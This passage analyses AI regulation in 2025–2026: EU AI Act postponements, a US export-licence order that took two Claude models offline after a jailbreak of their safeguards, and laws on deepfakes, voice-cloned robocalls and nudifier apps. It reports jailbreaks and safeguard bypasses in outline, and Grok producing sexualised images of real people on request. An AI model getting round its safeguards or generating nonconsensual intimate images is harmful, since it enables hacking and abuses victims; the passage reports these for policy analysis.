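The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties for both. The law firm Orrick lists the new dates in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

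| | General-purpose models | High-risk: listed uses | High-risk: regulated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the April 2021 proposal? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Original start of duties | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Current start of duties | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Time from the 2021 proposal to the current start | 4 years 3 months | 6 years 7 months | 7 years 3 months |

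Both groups of high-risk duties will take longer to arrive than the GDPR's did. According to Orrick, a system already on the market in December 2027 will have to meet the duties for listed uses only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. This gives makers a reason to launch before that date.

Missing technical standards were an important cause of the delay, according to Orrick. A company that sells hiring software, for example, needs to know how to prove that its training data is good enough, and the standards bodies had not finished the documents explaining how. The general-purpose chapter could have had the same problem, but it provided for a Code of Practice to fill the gap. The Code was published 69 days late, but still before the duties took effect.

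The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, saying that its consultations that year had revealed problems in implementing the Act. The amendments were in force by the end of July 2026, days before the original deadline for listed uses. The EU took about eight months to postpone duties that had taken more than three years to enact. US officials loosened their controls on the H200 chip similarly quickly, but they did not need a legislature to do so.

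The Omnibus also strengthened the Act in some ways. It banned "nudifier" apps and other systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and it made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The member states were more cautious about how the Office should use this authority. Agence Europe reports that an earlier version of the text would have required the Office to open proceedings on reasonable suspicion, but a compromise text in the Council would have let it choose whether to do so.

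### Selective speed or a half-delayed law

These dates could mean that the EU moved quickly where it saw the greatest danger. The Omnibus supports this reading. Legislators reopened the Act while companies were asking for a general pause, but as Wilson Sonsini notes, they left the start of enforcement for general-purpose models unchanged. Keeping a date under that kind of pressure is a stronger sign of priority than setting one without it.

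But the difference may also reflect how much work each part needed. For general-purpose models, one office had to deal with a few dozen developers and prepare a code, guidelines and a template. The high-risk rules cover thousands of companies in many industries and depend on national authorities in 27 countries. Legislators who cared equally about both parts might still have finished the general-purpose rules first.

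A harsher interpretation is that the EU passed an ambitious law and then shelved its core. The high-risk rules protect people who never chose to use AI, such as job applicants rejected by software, and these people must wait at least 16 months longer for that protection than originally scheduled. Companies have also learned that they can get a delay if the standards are late, and some of them help write those standards. This makes legislators' other deadlines less credible, including the August 2027 deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025.

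Both interpretations fit the facts, but they have different implications for misuse. The high-risk duties apply mainly to companies and public bodies that use AI openly, and a fraudster would ignore them whenever they took effect. Postponing them therefore harms job applicants more than potential victims of crime. The general-purpose chapter, which requires developers to check whether their models could help with hacking or weapons, took effect roughly on schedule.

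The Commission gained its powers on schedule, but that was 44 months after ChatGPT's release. By the following month, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable successor. For most of those 44 months, a developer that neglected the risk of misuse would have faced no penalty under the Act. The Commission has still not ordered anyone to withdraw a model. The US government, which had no statute on AI models, took two models offline in June 2026, before the Commission had the power to do so.

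## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let foreigners use its two newest Claude models, released three days earlier, without a licence. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide that evening. None of the rules on chatbots or chips came as quickly. The order also dealt more directly with misuse, because officials feared that people would get around one model's safeguards and use it for hacking.

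### Mythos Preview and AI-assisted hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find several weaknesses in a piece of software on its own and combine them into a single attack. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fix this code* that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses to test hacking ability.

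Anthropic gave access to the preview only to a small group of industry partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The partners were to use the model for defence.

A purely defensive version of such a model is hard to build because finding a weakness is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it. A government that cuts off access therefore stops some attackers and some defenders.

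### The voluntary order of 2 June

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked closely with US officials from about 21 April while they developed a policy on such models. President Trump signed the resulting executive order on 2 June, roughly two months after the preview. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, set out how the system should work:

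1. Within 60 days, federal agencies develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and choose a threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely.
4. The developer then releases it first to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government.

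Developers can decline to take part. The order also rules out using it to create any mandatory licensing or preclearance for new AI models.

Other parts of the order deal with misuse without restricting models. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes.

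The White House had nearly signed a slightly stronger version in late May. It had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony, but cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, campaigned against the order overnight, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the US lead over China.

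The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, but lobbying cut that to 30. The two texts were otherwise nearly identical. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them, but both texts ruled out mandatory licensing.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the final order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to what he called "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to gain more control over AI. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to compel a developer.

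### Eighteen days under the licence requirement

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 0 |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter, and Anthropic switches off both models | 3 |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government | 14 |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts selected users of Mythos 5 | 17 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | 21 |
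| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | 22 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong restrictions and gave only Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer. Fable 5's safeguards include training it to refuse dangerous requests and using classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful.

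Anthropic says that US and British government testers, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters, whose report Dawn carried, that the government had approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, then found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House. Kahn notes that it is unclear why Amazon decided to test the safeguards.

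Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, in an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The US had used the same kind of letter to stop Nvidia's chip exports in 2022. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence, until further notice, to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches.

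Because the order used the phrase "foreign person", it also applied inside the United States. Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen in California counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore no longer work on the models without a licence.

Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that it had about 90 minutes to comply. Checking each customer's passport would not have been enough, because other companies build Claude into their own products, and a single program may pass on requests from thousands of people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a firm could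 break the rule if its software automatically sent a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

Andrew Reddie, a security scholar at Berkeley, writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The technical explanation is still plausible, since online services rarely need to know their users' citizenship.

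Anthropic and the government then negotiated almost every day. On 15 June, the company's technical staff met Commerce officials and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in Washington. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, and a list of organisations and their foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

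The model with fewer safeguards came back first because Anthropic offered it only to users whom the government could check by name. Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. Miller (2026) writes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the withdrawal followed a review of the national security concerns.

The letter became binding, took effect and applied to a named firm on the same day, so the times to rule, application and enforcement were each three days from the models' release, or about two months from Mythos Preview. The comparison with the withdrawal is more telling, because the government took six times as long to settle its concern as it had taken to act on it.

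### Whether export law covers the use of a model

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In 2022, BIS, the export control bureau, had avoided using the Act's procedure for emerging technologies. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

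The use of these powers was new in three ways:

- **The model as technology.** Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The Biden administration's diffusion rule had covered a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but not the model itself. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that people needed Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use.
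- **Remote use as an export.** Anthropic's customers send text to a server and receive text back, while the model stays where it is. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions, which are still on the BIS website.
- **A worldwide ban.** The regulation on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, including citizens of close US allies.

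Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would let BIS regulate remote access, as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS could not already do so. That is fairly weak evidence, because sponsors sometimes write a bill just to remove doubt about an existing power. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence because BIS wrote them.

A practical argument for a worldwide ban was that a ban on access from China alone would have been easy to get around, since Chinese users had reached ChatGPT through accounts bought on the black market. But an intelligence service could buy an American's account just as easily, so a rule based on nationality has much the same weakness.

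Mayer Brown writes that, given the models' reported hacking ability, the finding of a risk from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis in public information. But it objects that this risk does not explain why the requirement covered every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies and, if not, what authority it had for skipping that process. They also asked whether officials had first invited Anthropic to pause the model voluntarily, and what would persuade officials to lift the restriction. They requested answers by 26 June.

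Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, brought the first legal challenge on 23 June, in federal court in Washington. The company is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes.

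Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. Courts usually decline to judge an order that no longer applies, though Legion could argue that the government kept the right to impose it again. The dispute left the central legal question open, and BIS could make the same claim about another company's model.

The chip rule of November 2026 restricted chip sales to data centres, so BIS did not have to argue that renting a computer is an export.

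### How strong the case for the order was

Lutnick justified the order by writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters. Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by NewsTimes, notes that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says the administration reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable's safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

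A senior official also blamed the company's conduct, saying that the way Anthropic responded to the concerns had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration contacted the company on 12 June, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to respond to the concerns before the letter.

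Anthropic presented the bypass as minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said the technique had revealed a small number of simple weaknesses that were already known. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government. But its later account of 30 June added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness.

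The company then tested other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one piece of attack code. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service could already get almost everything the bypass offered from a Chinese model.

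Some press reports described a more serious bypass. According to Mayer Brown's summary, they claimed it gave access to Fable's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown weaknesses and writing working attacks. Amazon's report could settle the disagreement, but only a few outsiders have seen it.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the firm Luta Security, is one of them. She has advised on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and technology with military uses. She concluded that the researchers had got Fable to do ordinary defensive work and called the export restrictions "heavy handed". Her expertise is directly relevant, but Anthropic had given her the report and asked her to review it.

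More than 100 security specialists, including staff of Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on the same side, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses but "not uniquely good", and that taking away the best defensive tools without good reason was dangerous. Many of them use such models at work, so they had something to lose from the order. The letter is based on their professional experience rather than a test of Fable.

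CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran the most independent test, examining Fable's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That would count against the department's decision, though the wording is Anthropic's, and strong safeguards can still have a weakness.

On this evidence, the bypass was a weak reason for such a broad order. The government had a better argument available. Fable is the same model as Mythos 5, so anyone who defeated all its safeguards would get a much more dangerous tool than GPT-5.5. Anthropic itself says that a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, will probably emerge eventually. On 12 June, officials had just learned of one bypass and could not know whether it would lead to a broader one. A short pause would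 have given them time to find out.

That argument would justify a pause of several days while testers looked for a wider hole, but it does not explain why officials singled out one company. Every developer's safeguards have holes of this kind, and Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to all of them would stop nearly all new releases. CyberScoop notes that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar abilities.

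Political hostility is another possible explanation. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, questioned whether objective security concerns motivated this order. Kahn cites an Axios report that officials saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have contributed to the order.

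But the administration also slowed down a rival. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved. This suggests officials were worried about hacking by AI in general. They still treated the two companies differently, making a request to OpenAI but threatening Anthropic with prosecution.

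### Why the letter worked within hours

Anthropic could obey so quickly because it controlled every copy of the models. They ran on its own servers and those of a few cloud companies, so it could withdraw them all at once. A developer of closed models is therefore an even tighter chokepoint than Nvidia, whose chips remain in use after it stops selling them.

The same letter could do little about an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions for this reason. The United States therefore kept a heavily guarded model offline for 18 days while people could still download another that, according to Anthropic's tests, could reproduce the findings that had caused the alarm.

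Axios reports that the shutdown also left US allies less able to protect themselves against hackers. There is no sign that the order prevented any attacks, although successful prevention rarely leaves evidence. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no bypass of Fable's safeguards that had led to harm.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the user is notified and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

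Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem, and the 99 per cent figure counts against that, at least for the technique in the report. She had also predicted that trying would only weaken the model for defenders, which the extra refusals confirm.

A made-up example shows why such refusals are hard to avoid. Suppose attackers send 100 out of a million coding requests, and the classifier blocks 99 of those but also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would turn away 9,999 honest requests, or 101 for every attacker's request it blocked. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a small bypass is more likely to reach ordinary tasks than dangerous ones.

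The company is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft uses four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what people can already do with other tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- How easily can other people find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two questions. It would score higher on the last, because the press described it within days. A shared scale like this would have given officials a basis for deciding whether the finding justified an emergency order. But the scale would apply to the products of the companies that wrote it.

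According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for and deal with security risks, work with officials on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, the company offered early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It also promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government research.

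Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms are not public and that Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if "circumstances change". Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to a hearing or an appeal. Early access was voluntary for developers under the executive order, but Spencer Fane argues that after the shutdown, the threat of another such letter made the system coercive in practice.

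The argument over the June order was mostly about procedure and evidence. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to stop a dangerous release, but it wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Warner also called on Congress to pass a law on testing and approving the most advanced models.

The administration completed the executive order's testing framework by its deadline of 1 August, 60 days after Trump signed the order. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this on 3 August without describing the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but still unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

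There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them and attackers could learn what the government considers most dangerous. Withholding the procedure is harder to justify, because a smaller developer that had not seen the draft could not know how officials would choose the trusted partners or what would happen if it declined to take part. The framework also left in place the power that Commerce had used in June, so a company could complete the voluntary tests and still receive a letter shortly after releasing its model.

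## Rules against deepfakes and cloned voices

Deepfakes are realistic synthetic images, video or audio of real people. They had already harmed many people when governments acted against them, whereas the order against Anthropic addressed attacks that officials feared but nobody had reported. Deepfake software does what an ordinary user asks, and the victim is someone else, who may never have used it. There are thousands or millions of users, so a regulator cannot deal with them one at a time, the way BIS deals with chip exporters.

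Four rules against such misuse fit the same clock as the earlier cases.

| Rule | Trigger | Time to rule | Time to application | First enforcement under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on cloned voices in robocalls | Fake Biden calls, 21 January 2024 | 18 days | 18 days | No clear case, as the best-known penalties came under other rules |
| South Korean law on sexual deepfakes | President's call for action, 27 August 2024 | 50 days | 50 days | Police were already making arrests under an older offence |
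| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Fake nudes of Texas schoolgirls, October 2023 | 19 months | 31 months for platforms | 31 months (warning letters) |
| EU ban on "nudifier" systems | Grok's images, counted from 1 January 2026 | 7 months | 11 months | None in the first days |

### Cloned voices in US robocalls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received automated calls in a voice that sounded like President Biden's, urging them to stay at home. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, adopted a ruling against such calls on 2 February and released it six days later.

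The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) interprets a 1991 law that restricts calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The commissioners agreed unanimously that a voice generated by AI is artificial, so they needed no new statute. The FCC's inquiry into the question began in November 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024). Before the fake Biden calls, 26 state attorneys general had already sent comments.

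Robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal in the United States under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, mainly that the caller needs the recipient's prior consent (Wiley, *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI*, 2024). The FCC (2024) overstated the change when it announced that it had made these voices illegal in robocalls. When callers break the rules, the FCC can fine them and block telephone companies that carry the calls, and victims can sue for damages (Brownstein, *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*).

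The penalties in the New Hampshire case did not depend on the ruling. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, US$6 million in September 2024 for disguising the number they came from. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay US$1 million for failing to verify caller identities properly. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) notes that the FCC had sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company that originated the calls before it issued the ruling. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

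The FCC's ruling put no duties on companies that sell voice-cloning software. Within a week of the calls, one of them, ElevenLabs, had already suspended the account that reportedly made the recording. No regulator had ordered it to do so, so it was probably responding to the publicity.

There appears to be no count of cloned-voice calls from before and after the ruling, so nobody can say whether it reduced them. Complaints would be a poor substitute, because people don't notice that a good clone is fake. The ruling probably deters businesses that make automated calls under their own names. It is less likely to deter a fraudster who imitates a grandchild in trouble, because that fraud was already illegal.

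### South Korea's law on sexual deepfakes

In August 2024, South Korean police found a group on the messaging app Telegram in which 1,200 members shared sexual deepfakes along with victims' addresses and student IDs. Fortune (2024) reported that a web page listing affected schools and universities drew three million views within days. President Yoon Suk Yeol called for a thorough investigation on 27 August, and the cabinet held an emergency meeting the next day. The National Assembly passed a law on 26 September, 30 days after the president's call, and it took effect on 16 October.

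South Korea's deepfake offence took effect in June 2020 and covered only images made for distribution. Lee's *Deepfake and Acquaintance Abuse Punishments Surge* reports that police had arrested 248 people under it by November 2021. OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) reports that police made arrests in only 48 per cent of fake sexual image cases in 2023, a much lower rate than for other digital sex crimes. About half of the defendants who reached court received suspended sentences.

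The 2024 law fixed known gaps in a law passed four years earlier. It removed the need to prove an intention to distribute. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* (2025) reports that it also made possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison.

Police figures show a sharp rise in activity after the scandal:

| Period | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
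| Before the crackdown of 28 August 2024 | Deepfake reports per day | 1.85 |
| 28 August to 25 September 2024 | Deepfake reports per day | 12.66 |
| January to 25 September 2024 | Deepfake suspects | 387 |
| January to late October 2024 | Deepfake suspects | 506 |
| November 2023 to October 2024 | Suspects in all online sex crimes | 2,406 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | Suspects in all online sex crimes | 3,557 |
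| November 2024 to October 2025 | Deepfake cases | 1,553 |

The 2024 figures come from two Asia Economy articles, *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* and *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. The figures for the following year come from The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025), and the earlier total for all online sex crimes comes from The Korea Herald.

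Abuse cannot have grown sevenfold in the month when the police began their crackdown, so much of the jump must have come from victims who had not previously gone to the police or who had just learned of older images. The later rise in suspects is just as ambiguous. The police attributed it partly to better AI tools and partly to the wider law, which made suspects of some people whose conduct had previously been legal. A successful law of this kind would at first increase recorded crime.

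Longer data series do not settle the question. Yoon (2025), in *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, gives 52 deepfake cases for 2022 and 548 for 2024. But the police received 367 reports in four weeks of 2024, so the annual figure probably counts something narrower than reports. Comparing it with the 1,553 cases for 2025 could therefore mislead.

Counts of deepfakes measure the harm more directly than counts of arrests do. *In the Age of AI*, an article in the graduate-school magazine Novasia, reports that South Korea's internet content regulator reviewed 1,900 deepfakes in 2021, more than 15,800 in the first seven months of 2024, and over 23,000 in 2024 as a whole. If the figures are comparable, the monthly average fell from about 2,260 in January to July to about 1,440 in August to December. That would fit the police's statement in October that the trend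 had slowed. However, the article mixes images with reported cases, and it gives no figures for 2025, so it doesn't show whether any fall lasted.

Teenagers' share of deepfake suspects fell from 84 per cent in September 2024 to about 62 per cent over the year to October 2025. The new penalties may have deterred teenagers, or the police may have caught more adults once possession became a crime.

The main change by a company was Telegram's pledge of a zero-tolerance policy on illegal deepfakes, reported in ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*. France had arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in the same month as the scandal, so South Korean pressure was not the company's only reason to cooperate. Two years later, a police officer, a legislative researcher and a media regulator told a forum in Seoul that offenders still often used overseas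 platforms beyond the reach of the Korean authorities. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports that they warned that the institutions meant to stop the abuse were falling further behind it.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The United States took much longer to pass a national law. In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of several girls at his school. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act the following year. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

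According to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the Act's ban on knowingly publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or synthetic, took effect immediately. Platforms had another year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026 they must give people a way to request the removal of such an image, and must take it down, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), these duties apply broadly to websites, apps and online services that host users' material, and each violation carries a civil penalty of US$53,088.

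The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platform duties. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that the FTC sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others in the week before the deadline. FTC (2026) announces a website for complaints about platforms that have no removal process. One day after the duties began, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

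The complaint in the letters was that these companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. The platform duties do not ban the tools, so a nudify site could fix that by adding a request form and still make nude images of anyone whose photograph a customer uploaded. The customer might commit a crime by publishing an image, but the victim would have to find it before anyone removed it.

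By early December 2026 the FTC appeared not to have sued any company under the Act. In September it was still asking the public for reports in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). The Act did require companies that host users' posts to add a reporting system if they lacked one. But there seem to be no public totals of requests, of images that platforms removed within 48 hours, or of images that reappeared elsewhere. These figures should be easy to collect, because each request creates a record. They would show how well platforms remove images after a victim complains, but not whether there were fewer images, since a fall in requests could also mean that fewer victims knew where to complain.

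### Grok's undressing images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. They could do this in a public reply, with a few words and somebody else's picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number showing children at 23,000 or more.

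Governments responded with powers they already had. India's IT ministry ordered that Grok stop generating obscene content, and the European Commission ordered that all documents about Grok be kept (Storyboard18, *Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok over surge in non-consensual AI-generated sexual imagery*). Indonesia then blocked the chatbot on 10 January 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*), and Malaysia blocked it the next day. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026).

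On the Monday, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content, according to Engadget's *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal*.

X changed Grok within days. *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X's Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images* (Abo Marq, 2026) reported on 15 January that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them undressed. X could make this change centrally, much as Anthropic could withdraw Fable. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access by early February. Several governments, the press and the public pressed the company in the same fortnight, so it is impossible to tell how much the two blocks contributed to the change.

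The change seems to have reduced the number of images posted publicly without ending the abuse. When Reuters reporters tested Grok some weeks later, its account on X was producing fewer sexualised images than before. But the separate Grok chatbot still met most of their requests for such images, even when they said that the person in the photograph did not consent.

A formal decision has taken far longer. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January and had not decided the case by early December. The act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok, and that the case tests whether the EU can enforce the law at all, because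 nobody disputes that images of child abuse are illegal.

### The EU's ban on nudifier systems

Members of the European Parliament responded to the spread of nudifier apps by proposing to ban them under the AI Act. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) notes that the apps had been causing scandals for years, but that Grok drew by far the most attention. In September 2023, for example, schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain, discovered that boys had circulated fake nudes of them. The ban began to apply more than three years after that scandal.

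After Grok, the EU moved much faster because legislators could add the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a pending bill to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 7 May 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, legislators adopted the final text on 29 June and it entered into force on 27 July. Companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems, with no exemption for products already on sale.

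The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. It also covers those that produce realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Cooley sets out how it applies to different companies and users:

- A provider may not sell a system in the EU if it is intended to make such material. This covers an app that advertises undressing.
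- A provider may not sell a general system either if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without major technical changes, and it lacks adequate safeguards. An image editor or a chatbot such as Grok could fall under this rule.
- Someone who uses a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

The second rule matters most for obedient AI, because an image generator that follows every instruction would not comply with it. The EU has in effect required providers to make their systems refuse one kind of request. Providers need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures, so a company would not automatically be in breach if a determined user tricked its system once. Köver points out that OpenAI and Google already block such requests, though users can get around the blocks.

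On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect, Mantzarlis and a colleague checked the ten most-visited nudifier websites and found nine still accessible in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline.

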